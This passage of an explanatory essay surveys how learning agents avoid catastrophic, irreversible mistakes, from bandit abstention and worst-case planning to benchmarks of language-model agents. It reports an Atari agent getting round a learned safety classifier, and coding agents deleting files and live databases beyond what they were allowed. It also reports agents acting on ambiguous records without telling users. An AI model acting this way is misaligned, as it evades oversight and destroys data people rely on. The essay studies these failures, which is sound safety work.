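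This works for destruction, which the theorems can treat as a state with no reward and no exit. It doesn't work as well for damage that changes how the agent learns. Suppose the mentor's usual route takes the robot past a magnet that scrambles its stored answers. This does no harm while the mentor is steering, because the mentor relies on their own memory, so they have no reason to choose another route. If the magnet erased the answers, the robot would only have to ask again. Scrambled answers are worse, because they might include a false record of the mentor crossing thin ice. The theorems don't cover this case, because they all assume that the environment can't alter the agent's history. To prevent such damage, the mentor would have to know how the robot learns as well as what would destroy it.

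## What protects an agent that has no mentor?

It may be hard to find a mentor who knows both what would destroy a robot and how the robot learns. *Learning When Not to Learn* adds that as AI systems multiply, there may not be enough people to supervise them all. Without a mentor, an agent can decline to act, plan for the worst, rely on what its designers already know, or practise where mistakes can be undone. Each of these protects the agent only if a particular assumption about the danger holds.

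### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* studies abstention in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards it must learn. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers. It can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit by following a task policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

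The policy works well on familiar inputs, which are at the origin in the model, and the distance ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what reward committing would have brought. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with making the better choice at every step.

Two impossibility results limit what an agent without a mentor can achieve, and one shows that it needs caution. Suppose committing gives a reward of 1 − ‖x‖, and the inputs come from a distribution with an infinite average distance from the origin, such as the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Any algorithm that always commits at the first step then has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms do this because they begin by trying every option once.

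The other result shows that caution may not be enough. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, L is 1 and every input is at a distance of 1,000. In one world, committing always gives a reward of 1, and in another it always gives −999. An agent that never commits forgoes a total reward of 1,000 in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with a safe option, and the agent can't learn which world it is in from anything near home.

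The paper's algorithm works between these extremes. It always abstains on inputs further than ln T from the origin, apart from a thin margin. It divides the trusted region inside that distance into small cubes with sides of w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and commits in a cube unless

$$\hat\mu+\gamma(k)+L\sqrt{n}\,w<0$$

Here μ̂ is the average of the k rewards the agent has received in that cube, γ(k) is a margin for chance that shrinks as k grows, and the last term allows for differences between inputs in the same cube. The agent therefore stops committing in a familiar cube only when even a favourable reading of the evidence implies that committing there is harmful.

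With one-number inputs and a million steps, the trusted region extends about 13.8 to each side of the origin and contains about 2,800 cubes. If L is 1, no commitment inside it can cost more than about 14. The bound on expected regret has two parts. Learning inside the region costs at most of the order of

$$T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Abstaining outside the region costs at most T times the probability that an input falls there. If the inputs follow a standard Cauchy distribution, about 4.6 per cent of them fall outside, so an agent whose policy would have worked everywhere gives up about 46,000 of a possible million.

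In simulations of up to 500,000 steps, the algorithm did well whether or not strange inputs were common, and whether or not the policy worked on them. A standard algorithm that explores every region did well in three of the four combinations but failed badly in the fourth, where strange inputs were common and committing on them was ruinous.

The guarantee depends on danger increasing gradually with distance from familiar situations. A cliff edge beside a safe path breaks that assumption, as does an anvil on a frayed rope. The paper also acknowledges that no error in its model is truly final, because a long enough run can absorb any single loss. The guarantee also requires that doing nothing be safe. A surgical robot may be able to stop and withdraw, but Hutter's robot can't save itself by standing still, because its battery is draining.

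### Planning for the worst

An agent that can't abstain can still choose the action with the best worst case, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, applies this rule to only part of an agent's uncertainty. Where the agent has grounds for assigning probabilities, it averages over its hypotheses as a Bayesian would. Where it has none, which is known as Knightian uncertainty, it keeps a set Ψ of hypotheses without weights and values a policy by

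$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f]=\inf_{a\in\Psi}a(f)$$

where f is the total reward and a(f) is the value that hypothesis a gives it. Each hypothesis also carries a constant that records the value of possibilities the agent has since ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its earlier plans.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version and tested it on a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this happens on about one pull in a hundred and each run lasts 100 steps.

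Pulling the trap therefore yields 9.6 less expected reward than pulling the other arm. In a safe world, avoiding the better arm reduces expected reward by 0.4 per pull. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays better should avoid it only if the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents start with a prior of either 99 or 1 per cent.

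| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

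The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulls the trap arm because it assigns only a 1 per cent probability to the arm being dangerous, which is below the threshold for avoiding it. Each harmless pull makes the agent more confident that the arm is safe. The first loss of 1,000 rules out the safe world, and the agent then switches arms, which it can do only because the loss leaves it running.

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives more reward and then pulls the other one. When the world is mostly safe, this loses a lot of reward. A median regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose the worse arm on 99 of 100 pulls and collected a reward of about 30 when it could have collected 70.

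With a correct prior, the ordinary Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the worst-case planner in the risky worlds. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case planning protects against a wrong prior, not that it is better in general. It also protects only against dangers in the agent's set of hypotheses. The experimenters had included the trap in that set, and without it the agent would have pulled the better arm.

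Worst-case planning can also stop an agent from using what it observes. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, however often the first one gives a reward, because 0.4 is the highest probability of reward it can guarantee. This is sensible if an adversary sets the probabilities, but the agent misses rewards it could have had if the environment is merely unfamiliar.

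### Rules, resets and simulators

If the designers know exactly which actions are fatal, they can forbid them. The usual formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process, where the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. An agent that knows the constraint from the start doesn't need to learn what is safe, but this works only for dangers somebody has already identified and can describe.

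Some methods assume less. They work when the agent doesn't know the constraint but has a fallback policy that satisfies it with room to spare. Suppose a delivery robot may cause at most 1 unit of damage per trip on average. Its usual route causes 0.5 units, and an untried route causes at most 10. The robot can try the new route on one trip in 19 and stay within its limit. If the damage on the new route has no known upper limit, the robot can't try it at all.

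An agent may also find gaps in a rule. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to imitate a person who blocked catastrophic actions in Atari games. In Road Runner, the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't recognise the danger. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

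Resets let an agent make mistakes freely, provided that someone can restore the world to its earlier state. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three requirements for exact restoration when an AI agent uses software tools: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever the agent acts for must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. They provisionally placed 115 of 536 tools in the least reversible of five classes. Their file experiments also showed that a successful reset can do damage, because restoring a saved copy undid the agent's edit but erased work that someone else had added since.

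A simulator avoids these problems because mistakes made in it do no harm outside it, but it can teach only the dangers its programmers included. An agent won't learn to avoid anvils from a simulator that doesn't model what an anvil does to a processor. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations that their laboratory training didn't cover.

### Deep learners that forget the cliff

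The agent also has to remember what it learns from practice. AIXI conditions on its whole history, so it never forgets. A deep reinforcement learner stores what it has learned in the weights of a neural network, which later training can overwrite.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed how forgetting leads an agent back to a catastrophe it had learned to avoid. The paper studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action with a neural network trained on stored experience, often only the most recent. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it become a tiny part of the training data. Updates about other situations change the same weights, so the estimates for the dangerous states drift and the agent tries them again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the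 network forgets the penalty too.

The simplest example is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right in steps of 0.01, with some random noise. Its position ranges from 0 to 1, and its reward equals its position. Going past either end is fatal. A good policy is to climb when low and turn back near the top. The deep Q-network (DQN) soon learned to do this, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, and it kept falling off the hill occasionally.

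Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network F that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states from separate stores, so the examples of danger never drop out. The DQN's training target then becomes

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, Q is the estimated value and λ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, fear that began only five steps before a fall came too late to help, so the researchers extended it to 20 steps.

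The agent scored more in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. It died less often in Asteroids, but about as often as before in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues also proved that fear lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 40 and a best policy that is in the danger zone 0.1 per cent of the time, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most 0.04.

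Intrinsic fear helps an agent remember catastrophes, but it doesn't ensure survival, because the agent has to die several times before the fear model F has any examples to learn from. Something also has to label those deaths as catastrophes.

Saunders and colleagues confirmed the forgetting in Pong. Their agent had mastered the game but still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 80 episodes, and the classifier blocked these attempts. Making the agent always take its preferred action didn't stop them, so random exploration wasn't the main cause. Switching off learning reduced them to 3 in 1,000 episodes, and combining the two changes eliminated them. While the agent was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

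Later researchers disagree about whether replaying the bad memories more often is enough. Lipton and colleagues tried this and saw no improvement over an ordinary DQN. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reports that keeping safe and unsafe experience in separate stores, with extra sampling from the unsafe one, does reduce forgetting. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) keeps the mistakes outside the network, in a database that blocks every agent in a group from repeating a mistake that any one of them has made.

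The problem persists when an agent moves on to a new task. *SafeAdapt* (2026) found that retraining could erase safe behaviour from an earlier task, even with elastic weight consolidation, a common method for protecting important weights. Its own method allows only weight changes that it can certify as safe for the old task. This preserved safety perfectly in two small grid worlds. However, the method has to check every safety-critical state, and in larger worlds the agent may become less able to learn the new task.

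### Danger learned second-hand

All these learners had to experience a catastrophe or have a person warn them in time. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, instead gave an agent a few examples of dangerous behaviour. In their test world, death ends the episode without any penalty, so the agent can't learn from the reward that dying is bad. It compares its behaviour with the remembered examples and penalises itself when they are similar. It learned to avoid the fatal states, though some settings of the fear threshold made it behave as if anxious.

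Language models get second-hand warnings on a far larger scale. They train on human accounts of poisonings, falls, crashes and deleted databases, often written by people other than the victims. A model can learn from this text that a command deletes files permanently without having run it. Such training supplies much of the knowledge of danger that AIXI lacks when it first encounters an anvil.

It hasn't stopped agents built on these models from making irreversible mistakes. These mistakes usually damage the user's data rather than the agent, but the difficulty is similar because the agent has to recognise an irreversible step before taking it.

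eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two cases from 2026. In one, the model ran destructive tests that cleared database tables. In the other, it deleted almost all the files on the Mac of the investor Matt Shumer, who had given it full access. The model's documentation had warned that it could assume an action was permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it.

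In the same month, Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a working database after mistaking it for a test copy. Backups recovered only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another case, in which the agent mishandled junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. In such cases, an agent needs to know that this database is the live one, or that this folder leads somewhere else, more than it needs a general warning about deletion.

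The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That figure doesn't give a rate without the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

Developers can learn from such incidents even if the agent does not. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions.

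### Knowing about a danger and noticing it

Controlled tests give better evidence than incidents. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask a question in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs.

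The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8 per cent of those that only asked for information. When the problem appeared during the task, 74 per cent of the failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

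Newer models do much better when there is a sign of trouble. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to take irreversible actions such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. In the difficult cases, two reservations matched the name, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents went ahead for each kind of search result. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

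| Matching reservations | What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One of them, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One of them, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One of them, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, yet most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of their runs. A line in the prompt that limited them to what the user's words authorised cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also helped. It then opened the second record in over 90 per cent of runs, up from under 10 per cent, and rarely acted wrongly.

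When the researchers added an undo tool that made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted despite the count, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs, so the user might have missed a mistake they could have reversed.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models notice an irreversible step in a setting where ordinary experience is misleading. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. Reading a record can therefore make permanent a fact that the agent needs to change. Human text gives a model little reason to expect that reading a record could be dangerous.

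DeepSeek Flash rarely read the record that acted as a trap. The other four models read it in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes. Three of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, played optimally when reading a record locked nothing, so the task wasn't too hard for them. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of the mistakes. They could work out what a record would lock, but did so reliably only when prompted to check.

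Better knowledge and more careful checking can't make up for missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted search gives the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent is equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases. It must therefore ask every time or risk being wrong. An agent near its first anvil is in the same position.

Designers can, however, change what the agent sees or make its actions easier to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't reduce the loss from an irreversible action once the agent has taken it, but that designers can limit such losses by providing reversible tools or leaving irreversible steps until last. Zhao and colleagues changed what agents saw in a simulated shop where two customers had the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed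 the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had when only one customer had that name and postcode.
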